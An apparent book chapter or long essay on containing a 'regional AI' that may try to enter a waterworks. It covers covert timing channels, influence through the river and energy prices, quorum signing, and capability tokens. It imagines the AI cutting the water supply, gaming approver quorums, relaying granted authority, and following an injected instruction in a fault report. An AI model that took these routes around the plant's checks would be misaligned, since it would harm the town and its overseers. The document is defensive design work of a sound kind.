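Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that conveys information through when something happens instead of what happens. The designers of KeyKOS admitted that their system still had such channels. For example, a program could time how long it took to read a shared page and so guess whether the page was already in memory. They thought that other activity would tend to hide the signal and that a virtual clock could remove it. Debugging does not solve the problem. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software that is working properly.

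Shapiro was somewhat reassured in 2005 that a covert channel lets a program disclose information but does not let an outsider steal it. Brunswick was unsure how useful this distinction was, since an attacker might exploit a bug to make a program disclose something. The Spectre findings, published in January 2018, strongly supported his doubt. To save time, modern processors guess what a program will do next and start on that work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. The findings showed that an attacker could provoke wrong guesses and then learn secrets from how those traces affected timing. The victim program does not have to be designed to communicate, and its code may pass every ordinary test of correctness.

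In 2019, Qian Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems provide "time protection", by analogy with the memory protection that stops programs from altering each other's data. The operating system divides shared hardware between programs where it can. Where programs must take turns, it clears the traces of one before the next begins and makes every switch take the same length of time.

Operating systems need help from the processor to do this fully. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed an instruction, fence.t, for RISC-V, an open standard for processors. It clears the traces that one program leaves inside a processor core, while the operating system divides up the hardware outside the core. Experiments in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) showed that a software-only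 defence was slow and left some channels open. *fence.t.s* (2024) adapted the method to faster processors that execute instructions out of order. Its procedure ends by waiting until the longest possible switching time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

Researchers are still working on the problem. Ramkrishnan and McCamant (2025), in *Shield Bash*, simulated a processor with two proposed defences against different attacks and found that the combination opened a new covert channel. Two papers from August and September 2026 propose further hardware changes. *dfence* (2026) concerns barriers that restrict the processor's guessing. *SCHERI* (2026) concerns CHERI, a family of processor designs with capabilities built into the hardware. The paper's threat model treats timing leaks as an additional problem even if an attacker can't break the capability protection, and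 excludes physical signals such as power use. For a waterworks, using a separate computer that never runs the controller's programs is probably better than waiting for these designs. The two sides then no longer share a cache, although the timing of their network messages can still carry information.

### Influence through the river and the market

Even perfect isolation of the plant's computers can't protect the plant from changes in its surroundings. Suppose the regional AI also operates the reservoir upstream. It could release less water until the plant's intake runs dry. It could raise the price of electricity during the hours when the plant has to pump, or publish a false forecast that leads the local agent to empty its tanks. It could also get a neighbouring plant to draw more from the river. It could do any of these things without entering the waterworks' computers or sending a hidden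 signal.

Such influence is hard to forbid because it can pass through a go-between, just as Alice could give Bob the text of a file he had no permission to read. Shapiro argued on a mailing list for Linux developers that no system can enforce a policy that keeps information from someone who is allowed to talk to a person who has it. Likewise, if the regional AI is allowed to direct a neighbouring plant on the same river, the waterworks can't stop the AI from affecting it through that plant.

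Noninterference doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on whether the plant's view includes the level of the river. If it does, the regional AI breaks the rule every time it adjusts the reservoir. If it doesn't, the rule allows the regional AI to cut off the water. The comparison is also questionable, because nobody operates the gates in a history without the controller's commands, and heavy rain might then cause a flood.

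This is an instance of a general objection to any rule that an AI may not affect people without their permission. Every action affects others. Even a computation that changes nothing else uses electricity, which slightly affects the grid and prices. Taken literally, the rule would forbid the controller to do anything. A usable rule needs a definition of which effects count, and people's intuitions about that are difficult to make precise.

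One reply is to protect only certain channels. The rule might cover the plant's computers, devices and communication lines, and perhaps its intake pipe, and leave everything else to ordinary law. Engineers can enforce and test such a rule, and proposals about the "boundaries" of agents are attempts to find a principled way to decide which channels to protect. But a controller that is barred from the pumps has more reason to use the river, and a very capable one would probably find routes that nobody had listed.

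Another reply is to allow indirect effects and hold somebody liable for the harm. Liability can cover effects that no engineer predicted, but it depends on evidence, and Lampson's contrast between wrong results and silent leaks applies here too. A dry intake is obvious, but a slightly higher price or a misleading forecast may be impossible to trace to a decision by the regional AI. Liability also works by deterrence, so it works only if the operating company can control its AI, and it leaves the AI able to do the harm.

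A limit on shared resources comes closer to technical enforcement. Suppose the plant needs 40 litres of water a second. A simple gate mechanism, outside the regional AI's control, could guarantee 60 and prevent the release from changing by more than 5 litres a second in any hour. A supply contract could fix the price in the same spirit. This is Lampson's masking in reverse, since it settles in advance how much the controller can vary the things that reach the plant. In place of exact noninterference, the requirement becomes a bound:

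```
|flow(w) − flow(purge(w))| ≤ d
```

Here d is the largest difference in flow the plant has agreed to tolerate. The limits have to be set together, because a small fall in the flow, a small rise in the price and a little extra demand from a neighbour might be serious in combination even if each is harmless alone. They also have to work in a drought, when the river may not be able to supply 60 litres a second to anyone.

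The best arrangement is probably to set fixed limits on the few resources that could shut the plant down and rely on liability for the rest. This still leaves open who may agree to change a limit. When several towns draw on the same river, an invitation from one town to alter the flow affects the others, so one local agent's consent is not enough.

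## From 1979: splitting the power to admit the controller among several parties

There is a reason to require more than one party's consent even when an invitation affects only one plant. If one key can admit the regional AI to pump 3, anyone who steals that key, or deceives or pressures its holder, can admit it too. A quorum is the minimum number of approvers needed to make an invitation valid. Cryptographers have found ways to divide a key so that any group smaller than the quorum cannot use it.

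### Dividing a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, this takes at least 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir used a polynomial instead. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To require k people, one chooses a random polynomial of that degree whose value at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each person a different point on it.

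The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Suppose the secret is 13, the prime is 17 and three people must cooperate. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks 10 and 2 at random and forms f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x². The shares are:

```
f(1) = 25, remainder 8
f(2) = 41, remainder 7
f(3) = 61, remainder 10
```

To recover f(0), the three holders use a method called Lagrange interpolation. Each share gets a multiplier λ, which depends only on the positions of the holders taking part:

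```
λ₁ = (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1)(3 − 1)) = 3
λ₂ = (1 × 3) / ((1 − 2)(3 − 2)) = −3
λ₃ = (1 × 2) / ((1 − 3)(2 − 3)) = 1

f(0) = 3 × 8 − 3 × 7 + 1 × 10 = 13
```

If holders 1 and 2 conspire without holder 3, they know only that the secret is 3 + y modulo 17, where y is the missing share. Each of the 17 possible values of y gives a different secret, and all are equally likely, so the two learn nothing about the secret. No amount of calculation would reveal it, whereas most cryptography relies on a calculation being too long for anyone to finish. This makes the method attractive against a controller of unknown ability.

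The dealer can issue more shares from the same curve, such as f(4) = 0 and f(5) = 11, and any three of the five will recover 13. The dealer can also draw a new curve through the same secret and hand out new shares. Shamir recommends doing this often, because an intruder can't combine shares from different curves, so a controller that obtained only one share from each curve would never have enough to recover the secret.

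The secret is most vulnerable when its holders use it. In Shamir's main example, a company signs its cheques with a device that reads any three executives' magnetic cards, builds a temporary copy of the signing key, and destroys that copy after signing. Whoever controls the device while the copy exists can keep it. If the waterworks had such a device, the regional AI would need to compromise it only once.

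### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signatures remove this weak point because nobody ever puts the key together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such method, which builds on an ordinary scheme called the Schnorr signature. A single Schnorr signer has a secret number s and publishes P = s·B. Here B is a fixed public value in a mathematical group where multiplying is easy but working backwards from P to s is infeasible. To sign a message m, the signer:

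1. picks a random number r, to be used only once, and computes R = r·B;
2. computes c = H(R, P, m), where H is a hash function;
3. computes z = r + c·s and publishes R and z.

Anyone can then check that z·B = R + c·P. Because z is a sum, several people can each contribute a part of it. Approver i, who holds share sᵢ, computes:

```
zᵢ = rᵢ + c × λᵢ × sᵢ
```

The terms λᵢ × sᵢ add up to s, as in Shamir's method, so the parts add up to a valid z. The random rᵢ hides each approver's share from the others. In FROST, each rᵢ combines two one-time numbers in a way that depends on the message and the participating approvers, which blocks a forgery that worked against earlier schemes. The approvers first publish commitments to their one-time numbers, then receive the message and return their parts. An approver who uses the same one-time numbers twice can reveal the key.

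A two-of-three scheme at the waterworks might give shares to the local agent, the duty engineer and a county water inspector. When pump 3 fails, the local agent writes the two-hour invitation, and the agent and the engineer each contribute part of the signature. If the engineer is asleep, the inspector can stand in. The program that checks invitations receives one ordinary signature, which a thief with one share can't produce. The signature doesn't show who took part, so the plant should record the approvals separately.

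However, this arrangement breaks the invitation rule, because the engineer and the inspector could admit the regional AI over the local agent's objection. Shamir's paper offers a remedy, which is to give some parties more shares than others. With a threshold of three, his company gives three shares to its president, two to each vice-president and one to each executive, so the president can sign alone. The waterworks could keep the threshold of three but give two shares to the local agent and one to each of the others. An invitation would then require the local agent and at least one of the others. But losing the local agent's shares would block every invitation.

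A dealer who creates the shares knows the whole key, so the company that runs the regional AI should not be the dealer. The approvers can instead generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever knows all of it. It matters less who runs the coordinator, which passes messages between the approvers. Connolly and colleagues say that nobody can forge a signature even if the coordinator is corrupt, as long as the number of corrupt approvers is below the threshold. The regional AI could therefore be the coordinator, but it could still fail to deliver messages or ask only the approvers most likely to agree.

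### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed a split key for a different purpose, to let the police listen to encrypted telephone calls. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government offered manufacturers strong encryption they could freely export, as long as it gave investigators a way in. A tamper-resistant chip called Clipper performed the encryption, using a cipher designed by the National Security Agency. Each chip had its own key, and according to Crypto Museum the government would split that key between two federal agencies. The initial choices were the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury. An investigator with legal authority to tap a phone would need both parts.

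Callers held no part of the key. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI's investigators. Splitting the key protected callers from one corrupt official or one careless agency, but gave them little protection from a government that wanted to misuse the system. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* finds that the risk of government abuse went unexplored, and quotes the cryptographer Phillip Zimmermann's 1996 warning to the Senate that voters sometimes elect very bad people. In ordinary escrow, a third party holds something under agreed terms that are or can be visible to everyone involved, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) points out, but Clipper's cipher was classified.

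The plan had failed by 1996. The digital rights group EFF attributes this to massive public opposition and to flaws that Blaze and other researchers demonstrated. In 1994 Blaze had shown that users could keep the encryption and defeat the escrow. A Clipper chip would decrypt a call only if the call came with a block of data from which investigators could recover its key. But the receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try about 65,000 fake blocks and expect one to pass. AT&T's telephone encryptor was the only product that contained the chip.

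Clipper also granted too much access at once. Investigators who had both parts of a chip's key could decrypt any call it had made or would make. A quorum that signs one invitation for two hours at pump 3 grants much less access, and the same approvers have to agree again for the next invitation.

### Key ceremonies for the internet's root

A more successful quorum protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses. The root zone, a short file at the top of the system, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .com and .nl. The signatures that let computers check these records depend on one master key. A subsidiary of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, uses this key at sites in California and Virginia, usually in four public ceremonies a year.

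IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that holds the key, and enough of them must stay while it is active. The officers must come from separate organisations that are not affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Seven other people hold shares for recovering the backups, which requires five of them to cooperate. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. The policy sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344, so the protection comes from restricting who has access to the cards.

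The officers' cards stay in safe deposit boxes at the two sites, and the officers carry the keys. In February 2020, a safe would not open the day before a ceremony. According to Davies, in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, drilling through its lock took about 20 hours over two days. Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the organisation had spread the officers around the world to reduce risk, which now made an ordinary ceremony very difficult. Four officers sent their credentials to staff members, who acted for them in April while the officers followed by video. When the idea first came up, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the model.

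The ceremony went ahead with the approval of ICANN's board and a public video stream. But for that day, staff of the organisation that the quorum was meant to check held the quorum's credentials. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) still allows a stronger form of this in an emergency. If the officers can't attend and a signature is about to expire, staff may drill open the boxes, provided that they film it and create attestations. The operator can therefore physically act without the quorum, though not without leaving a record. A controller that ran the building where the approvers kept their cards would have the same ability.

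The April ceremony also produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, so nobody would need to meet again that year. The waterworks could likewise sign a stock of invitations before a holiday, but whoever kept the stock could then admit the regional AI without asking anyone. IANA reduces this danger by making each signature valid for only 21 days and withholding later signatures until they are needed. Replacing the master key takes much longer. Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, expect the current replacement to finish in October 2026.

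### Several approvers, one mistake

The main argument for a quorum is that several people are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Suppose the waterworks has five approvers, each of whom wrongly approves 5% of the requests that they should refuse, and three must agree. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three approve a given bad request is:

```
10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116
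```

This is about 0.12%, or one bad request in 860. If all five approvers run the same AI model on the same information, they will nearly always approve or refuse together, so the error rate is close to 5% and the four extra approvers add almost no protection.

Even a little shared judgement can raise the error rate sharply. Suppose a common flaw makes all five decide alike on one request in ten, and they otherwise err independently. The error rate is then 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.12%, or about 0.6%, five times the independent figure. Buying models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

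These calculations also assume that mistakes happen by accident. But a controller trying to get in can search for an argument that works on one copy of a model, then use it on every other copy.

People can also fail together if they rely on the same software to show them what they are approving. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole cryptocurrency worth more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, although at least three people had to approve each transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers altered what the signers saw. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the attack to a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the outside service that Bybit used to collect approvals. The attackers tricked him, took over his workstation and stole temporary credentials for the service's cloud account. They worked during his normal hours to avoid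 notice. Their code specifically targeted Bybit's signers, according to an investigation by the security firm Sygnia described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that the wallet also allowed an operation that runs outside code with the wallet's authority. With valid signatures, the attackers used this operation to change the program that controlled the wallet, and then no longer needed anyone's approval. An invitation system could fail in the same way if an apparently ordinary repair request at pump 3 contained a change to the quorum's rules. Such changes should need a separate procedure and probably a higher threshold.

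Trail of Bits recommends that signers recompute the hash of each transaction on a separate, secure computer and compare it byte by byte with the one on their signing device. Connolly and colleagues similarly advise approvers to validate each message so that they don't sign whatever they are sent. At the waterworks, this comparison would reveal an invitation for pump 2 that was displayed as one for pump 3. It wouldn't show whether pump 3 was broken, so at least one approver also needs evidence from outside the regional AI's systems, such as an engineer's reading from a handheld chlorine tester.

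### When the quorum blocks help

Every additional approval that an invitation needs is another way for it to fail. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its own election because a trustee had irretrievably lost his part of the decryption key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association's explanation that three trustees each held one part, and that the system needed all three so that no two trustees could collude. heise online's *WTF* reports that two of the three parts will suffice in future. The association could hold the vote again, but a town with a failing chlorine pump may not have time to start over.

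The choice of threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose that each of the waterworks' five approvers also refuses, or can't be reached for, 10% of the requests that they should approve. If all these errors are independent, the results are:

| Approvals needed | Bad request gets through | Good request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
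| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The best row depends on how common bad requests are and how harmful each kind of error is. If one request in ten is bad, three of five is the best choice as long as a wrongful entry is between about 3.4 and 580 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Above that range, requiring four approvals is better, and below it, requiring two is better. But if all the approvers run the same model, changing the threshold has no effect, because about 5% of bad requests get through and about 10% of good ones fail in every row.

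The table also assumes that the parties vote on each request only once. If the regional AI could resubmit a bad request until it passed, a 0.12% error rate would give the request an even chance of passing within about 600 attempts. Only the local agent should be able to start a vote, and the system should limit how often the agent can ask again after a refusal.

Signing software can also cause delays. In FROST, if one chosen approver goes silent or sends a faulty part of the signature, the whole attempt fails and the coordinator has to try again with others. An additional protocol called ROAST handles this, but the plant would still need enough approvers awake at night, or an emergency exception for when they aren't.

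### Who should sit on the quorum

The regional AI's own subordinates should not count towards the threshold. An approver counts as a subordinate if the regional AI can retrain it, replace it, switch it off or control what it sees, because the regional AI can then probably obtain its vote whenever it likes. With three approvals needed from five, one subordinate among the approvers raises the chance of a wrongful entry from 0.12% to 1.4%, since the regional AI then needs only two of the other four. Two subordinates raise it to 14%, and with three the regional AI can enter whenever it wants.

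One argument for including subordinates among the approvers is that they may know the equipment better than anyone else. They could share that knowledge as advisers instead. A designer could also require a subordinate's approval in addition to a full quorum of independent approvers, because this extra requirement could keep the regional AI out but never let it in. The subordinate would then have a veto over repairs, but it can already decline to help with them.

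Local agents at neighbouring plants look like better candidates, since they understand waterworks and don't report to one another. They may all run the same model, though, and they may all get their fault reports from the regional AI. Human approvers have different weaknesses from AI ones, which is a good reason to have both. Humans are slower, and after a hundred sensible requests they may stop reading them. If they rely on an AI system's summary of each request, they also inherit its mistakes. A reasonable quorum for pump 3 might be the local agent with a veto, the engineer who can test the water, and an inspector whose employer and software have no connection with the regional AI.

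For the river, the obvious approvers are the towns that draw on it. Shamir noted that a threshold can let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block. With five towns and a threshold of four, no single town can stop a change in the flow, but any two can. This may be unfair to the last town downstream if it would bear most of the loss in a drought. That town could have a veto over releases below a certain level and an ordinary vote on everything else.

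## From 1988: how a local agent issues a limited invitation

A quorum settles who has to agree to an invitation, but the invitation must also let the controller do the repair and nothing else. One option is to give the controller an account at the plant with a list of permissions, but *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains why this can fail even if the controller is honest.

About eleven years earlier, Hardy's employer Tymshare was renting out time on its computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for the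 debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for each file. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because some customers had good reasons to write in other directories. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. In Hardy's solution, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no capability for the billing file then cannot make it the output file. An online discussion, *Confused Deputy*, identifies two conditions essential to the problem: the name does not carry the authority needed to open the file, and the program uses its own permission without anyone asking it to.

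### A controller with many invitations

The regional AI could become a confused deputy too. Suppose two plants, Eastfield and Westbrook, have both given it accounts for repairs. Westbrook asks it to write new settings to "doser 12", which is at Eastfield. The regional AI's software looks for an account that can reach doser 12, finds Eastfield's and writes the settings. Eastfield's computers allow this because the account is valid and the change is permitted. Westbrook has altered Eastfield's chlorine, perhaps by accident, and the regional AI has broken the rule by mistake.

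If each invitation identifies its device and grants the right to use it, Westbrook can pass on only the connections it has. Eastfield should therefore require every request to come with a specific invitation, and should take the target from that invitation rather than from a name in the message. It should not accept a request from the regional AI just because some invitation is in force.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, 2016). These attacks are a greater danger for AI systems that take instructions and data in the same stream of text. The security company Semgrep expects AI agents to multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates", and recommends capabilities (*Security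 Like It's 1977*, 2026).

Capabilities don't protect a deputy that chooses badly among those it holds. If Westbrook's fault report includes the sentence "first apply the same setting at Eastfield", the regional AI might follow it, using Eastfield's invitation. The regional AI could avoid this by running a separate copy of itself for each invitation, but Eastfield can't make it do this. Eastfield can only keep its invitation narrow enough that such a mistake does little damage.

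### An invitation inside one machine

Suppose the regional AI sends a repair program that runs on the plant's own computer. The local agent has a reference to the doser at pump 3, but passing on that reference would give away too much, because the doser also accepts commands to replace its software and silence its alarm. The local agent instead creates a wrapper, a small object that stands between the repair program and the doser:

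```
make_invitation(doser, clock, deadline, max_uses):
    uses = 0
    set_dose(x):
        if clock.now() ≥ deadline: refuse
        if uses ≥ max_uses: refuse
        if not (0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5): refuse
        uses = uses + 1
        doser.set(x)
    return set_dose
```

At nine o'clock the local agent runs this with pump 3's doser, the plant's clock, a deadline of eleven o'clock and a maximum of 20 uses. It gives the result, set_dose, to the repair program. The program can now set a dose of 0.5 to 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, up to 20 times, until eleven. Under the connectivity rule, it can't use set_dose to get direct access to the doser, the clock or the counter.

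The plant must control the clock, since a program that could set the clock could put off its own deadline. The wrapper must handle one call at a time, or two calls arriving together might both pass the check when only one use is left. The range check is safer in the form shown than as "refuse if x < 0.5 or x > 1.5". Most programming languages have a "not a number" value for which both of those comparisons are false, so it would pass the check and reach the doser.

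The wrapper applies the principle of least authority, which says a program should have only the authority it needs for its present job. It also allows attenuation, which means a holder can narrow a grant before passing it on. For example, the repair program could put a second wrapper around set_dose that accepts only 0.9 to 1.1, and give that to a testing tool. Each of the tool's calls must then pass both checks. If the second wrapper accepted 0 to 5 instead, the original would still reject everything outside 0.5 to 1.5.

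Under tight limits, if the fault turns out to be in the flow meter, the regional AI has to stop and the local agent has to go back to its quorum. A local agent in a hurry may grant too much authority to avoid this. One compromise is to invite the regional AI to read the relevant instruments first, and then write a narrow repair invitation based on what it finds.

### Carrying the invitation across a network

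If the regional AI stays on its own computers, the invitation has to reach it as data, usually called a token. The regional AI can copy a token as often as it likes, so the token can't keep count of its own uses. A program at the plant should therefore check the token when it arrives and connect the regional AI to a wrapper like the one above. The wrapper counts the uses, and every copy of the token leads to the same wrapper.

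In the 1990s, most digital certificates tied a public key to somebody's name. Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, published a format in 1999 whose main purpose is to record what a key may do. People often call it SPKI/SDSI, because it absorbed a related system for naming keys. Each authorisation has five parts: the key that grants the right, the key that receives it, whether the recipient may pass it on, the right itself and the period of validity. To check a chain of certificates, the plant combines them and keeps only what they have in common:

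| | From | To | May pass on | Right | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent's certificate | Local agent | Regional AI | Yes | Read and set dose, pump 3 | 9:00–11:00 |
| Regional AI's certificate | Regional AI | Testing tool | No | Read, pumps 2 and 3 | 10:00–12:00 |
| Result | Local agent | Testing tool | No | Read, pump 3 | 10:00–11:00 |

The right to read pump 2 disappears because the regional AI never had it. The format also lets a certificate name a group of keys and require a minimum number of them to act together.

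### Macaroons

Few online services adopted such certificates. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) suggested that cost and complexity might be the reasons, and proposed a lighter token called a macaroon. It is a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it, but it carries conditions on its use, called caveats.

Macaroons use HMAC, a hash function with a secret key. HMAC(k, m) is a short tag for message m. Nobody without the key k can feasibly compute the tag, and nobody can feasibly work back from the tag to k. Suppose the local agent and the plant's checking program share a secret key K. The local agent picks a random identifier, id, and computes:

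```
t0 = HMAC(K, id)
t1 = HMAC(t0, "device = pump 3 doser")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "operation = read or set dose")
t3 = HMAC(t2, "time < 11:00, 6 May")
```

Each tag becomes the key for the next one. The local agent sends the regional AI the identifier, the three caveats and t3, and keeps the earlier tags to itself. When a request arrives, the checking program uses the identifier to look up K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the tag in the token. It then tests every caveat against the request and refuses the request if any caveat is false.

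The regional AI can add a limit without asking anyone. To let its testing tool read the doser but not adjust it, it computes t4 = HMAC(t3, "operation = read") and sends the tool all four caveats with t4 in place of t3. The tool can't remove the new caveat, because a token with only the first three needs t3, and finding t3 from t4 would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output. Similarly, the regional AI can't remove the deadline, because it would need t2. It could append "time < 15:00", but the original deadline would still apply.

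This protects the plant only from whoever receives the narrower version. The regional AI keeps t3 after giving t4 to the testing tool, so it can still adjust the dose itself. The local agent can't add limits to a copy that the regional AI already has, so it must add them all before it sends the token.

A caveat may also require fresh proof from somebody else. Suppose the local agent wants the invitation to work only while the duty engineer's tests show that pump 3 is faulty:

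1. The local agent picks a random key r. It encrypts r, together with the condition, so that only the engineer's device can read them. Call the result c.
2. It encrypts r again using t3 as the key. Call this v.
3. It adds v and c to the macaroon as a fourth caveat, computes t4 = HMAC(t3, v and c), and sends the regional AI the token with t4.
4. The regional AI sends c to the engineer's device. If the latest test shows a fault, the device returns a second macaroon whose chain starts with HMAC(r, c). It can add caveats of its own, such as a ten-minute limit.
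5. The regional AI hashes the two final tags together, so that nobody can reuse the engineer's macaroon with a different invitation, and sends everything to the plant.
6. The checking program recomputes t3, uses it to decrypt v, and so obtains r. It can now check the engineer's macaroon too.

The regional AI can't forge the engineer's answer, because it has neither r nor t3. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) studied the security of several versions of the design. According to Birgisson and colleagues, the paper's proofs showed that the encryption must also detect tampering.

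### Public-key tokens

Checking a macaroon requires K, and anybody with K can create any invitation. An inspector who finds a macaroon in the plant's records therefore can't tell whether the local agent issued it or the checking program created it.

Birgisson and colleagues say that macaroons have no real advantage over systems like SPKI/SDSI except efficiency and ease of adoption. On their test server, computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, making an RSA signature (a common public-key type) took 458, and checking one took 27. This difference matters to a website handling millions of requests, but not to a waterworks issuing a few invitations a month. Madden (2024), in a talk on macaroons, also listed the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them. For invitations, a public-key token seems the better choice.

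Biscuit, now an Eclipse Foundation project, keeps the macaroon's ability to add limits but replaces the shared secret with signatures. Docs.rs' *Crate biscuit_auth* describes a token as a chain of signed blocks:

1. The local agent writes the first block and creates a new pair of keys. It signs the block and the new public key with its own secret key, and puts the new secret key in the token.
2. To narrow the token, a holder writes another block and creates another pair of keys. It signs the block and the new public key with the secret key it found in the token, then puts the newest secret key in its place.
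3. The next holder can add a block but can't alter or remove an earlier one, because it doesn't have the earlier secret keys.

Anyone with the local agent's public key can check the result. A macaroon's caveats are bytes whose meaning each designer has to define. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that Biscuit's developers found caveats hard to work with, so Biscuit expresses conditions in a version of Datalog, a small logic language. But the plant's checking program then has to evaluate rules that the regional AI may have written. One Biscuit library, Hackage's *Auth Biscuit*, has settings that limit the number of facts and steps and the time spent, and a plant should use such limits.

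UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network), a format for applications without a central server, is closer to SPKI/SDSI. Each grant identifies the giver and the recipient by their public keys, and the recipient signs with its own key whenever it uses the granted right or passes it on.

| | Who can check it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| SPKI/SDSI | Anyone with the issuer's public key | The key it names |
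| Macaroon | Only someone with the secret K | Anyone with a copy, unless a caveat requires a key |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Anyone with a copy, unless a rule requires a key |
| UCAN | Anyone with the issuer's public key | The key it names |

### Tokens anyone can use and tokens bound to a key

A bearer token is risky because copies end up in log files, backups and error reports. If the regional AI's maintenance contractor finds a bearer invitation in a log at ten o'clock, he can use it until eleven. Binding the token to a key removes this danger. The local agent writes the regional AI's public key into the invitation, and the plant accepts only requests signed with the matching secret key. The signature must cover the request itself and a number or time that the plant has not seen before, or an eavesdropper could send the same signed request again.

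Macaroons can include this requirement as a caveat. Madden's list of caveats also includes "cnf", a field for such a key in OAuth, the standard for letting one web service use a customer's account on another.

Binding stops thieves from using an invitation, but it doesn't restrict what the invited party does with it. The regional AI could lend its secret key to another system, or relay that system's commands, as Alice did for Bob. Marking an SPKI/SDSI certificate "may not pass on" doesn't prevent relaying either. Biscuit can seal a token, which Hackage's *biscuit-haskell-0.2.0.0* describes as preventing any further modification. The holder can still copy a sealed token, so sealing only removes the ability to narrow the right before sharing it. The local agent should assume that any permission it gives the regional AI also extends to the regional AI's associates.

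Key-bound grants do make it easier to establish responsibility, because every party that officially passes on a right must sign for it. Szabo points out in *Rights, Remedies, and Security Models* that under contract law, someone who delegates a duty stays liable if the delegate fails to perform it. He suggests treating computer authority the same way, with earlier holders answerable for abuse by later ones. The plant could then hold the regional AI's company responsible for what the testing tool did, without proving who controlled the tool.

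### Keeping the part that issues invitations small

All these tokens depend on a signing key or a shared secret. A local agent that is itself a large AI system should not hold either one directly, because anyone who tricked or hijacked the agent could then get unlimited invitations. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) solved a similar problem for OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers.

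OpenSSH needed full control of the machine to create sessions for its users, so a bug almost anywhere in its code could give an intruder the same control. Provos and colleagues split it into an unprivileged process that handles network traffic and a privileged one, called the monitor, that carries out a short list of requests. The list changes as the login proceeds. The private key stays in the monitor, and the network process can request a signature only once during login. If the network process sends a request that isn't on the list, the monitor shuts down.

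After the split, about 68% of the code, including outside libraries, ran without privileges. The monitor was 900 lines, and login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. Provos and colleagues found that the split would have contained several past bugs, including one in a compression library that no inspection of OpenSSH's own code could have found. They assumed the underlying operating system was secure, and a waterworks would have to assume the same.

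At the waterworks, the local agent would take the place of the network process, and a small issuing program would be the monitor. The local agent fills in a form with the device, operations, limits and duration. The issuing program creates the token only after checking that the device is on the plant's list, the duration is no more than two hours, no other invitation is open and the quorum has signed. The form should have fixed fields and no free text, so that an attacker has little to exploit.

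This arrangement limits the harm a hijacked local agent can do, but the agent could still request any invitation that meets the rules. OpenSSH's monitor checks the password itself, so a hijacked network process can't fake a successful login. The issuing program, however, can't check whether pump 3 is broken unless the engineer's test results reach it by a route the local agent doesn't control.

### When the weaker party grants the authority

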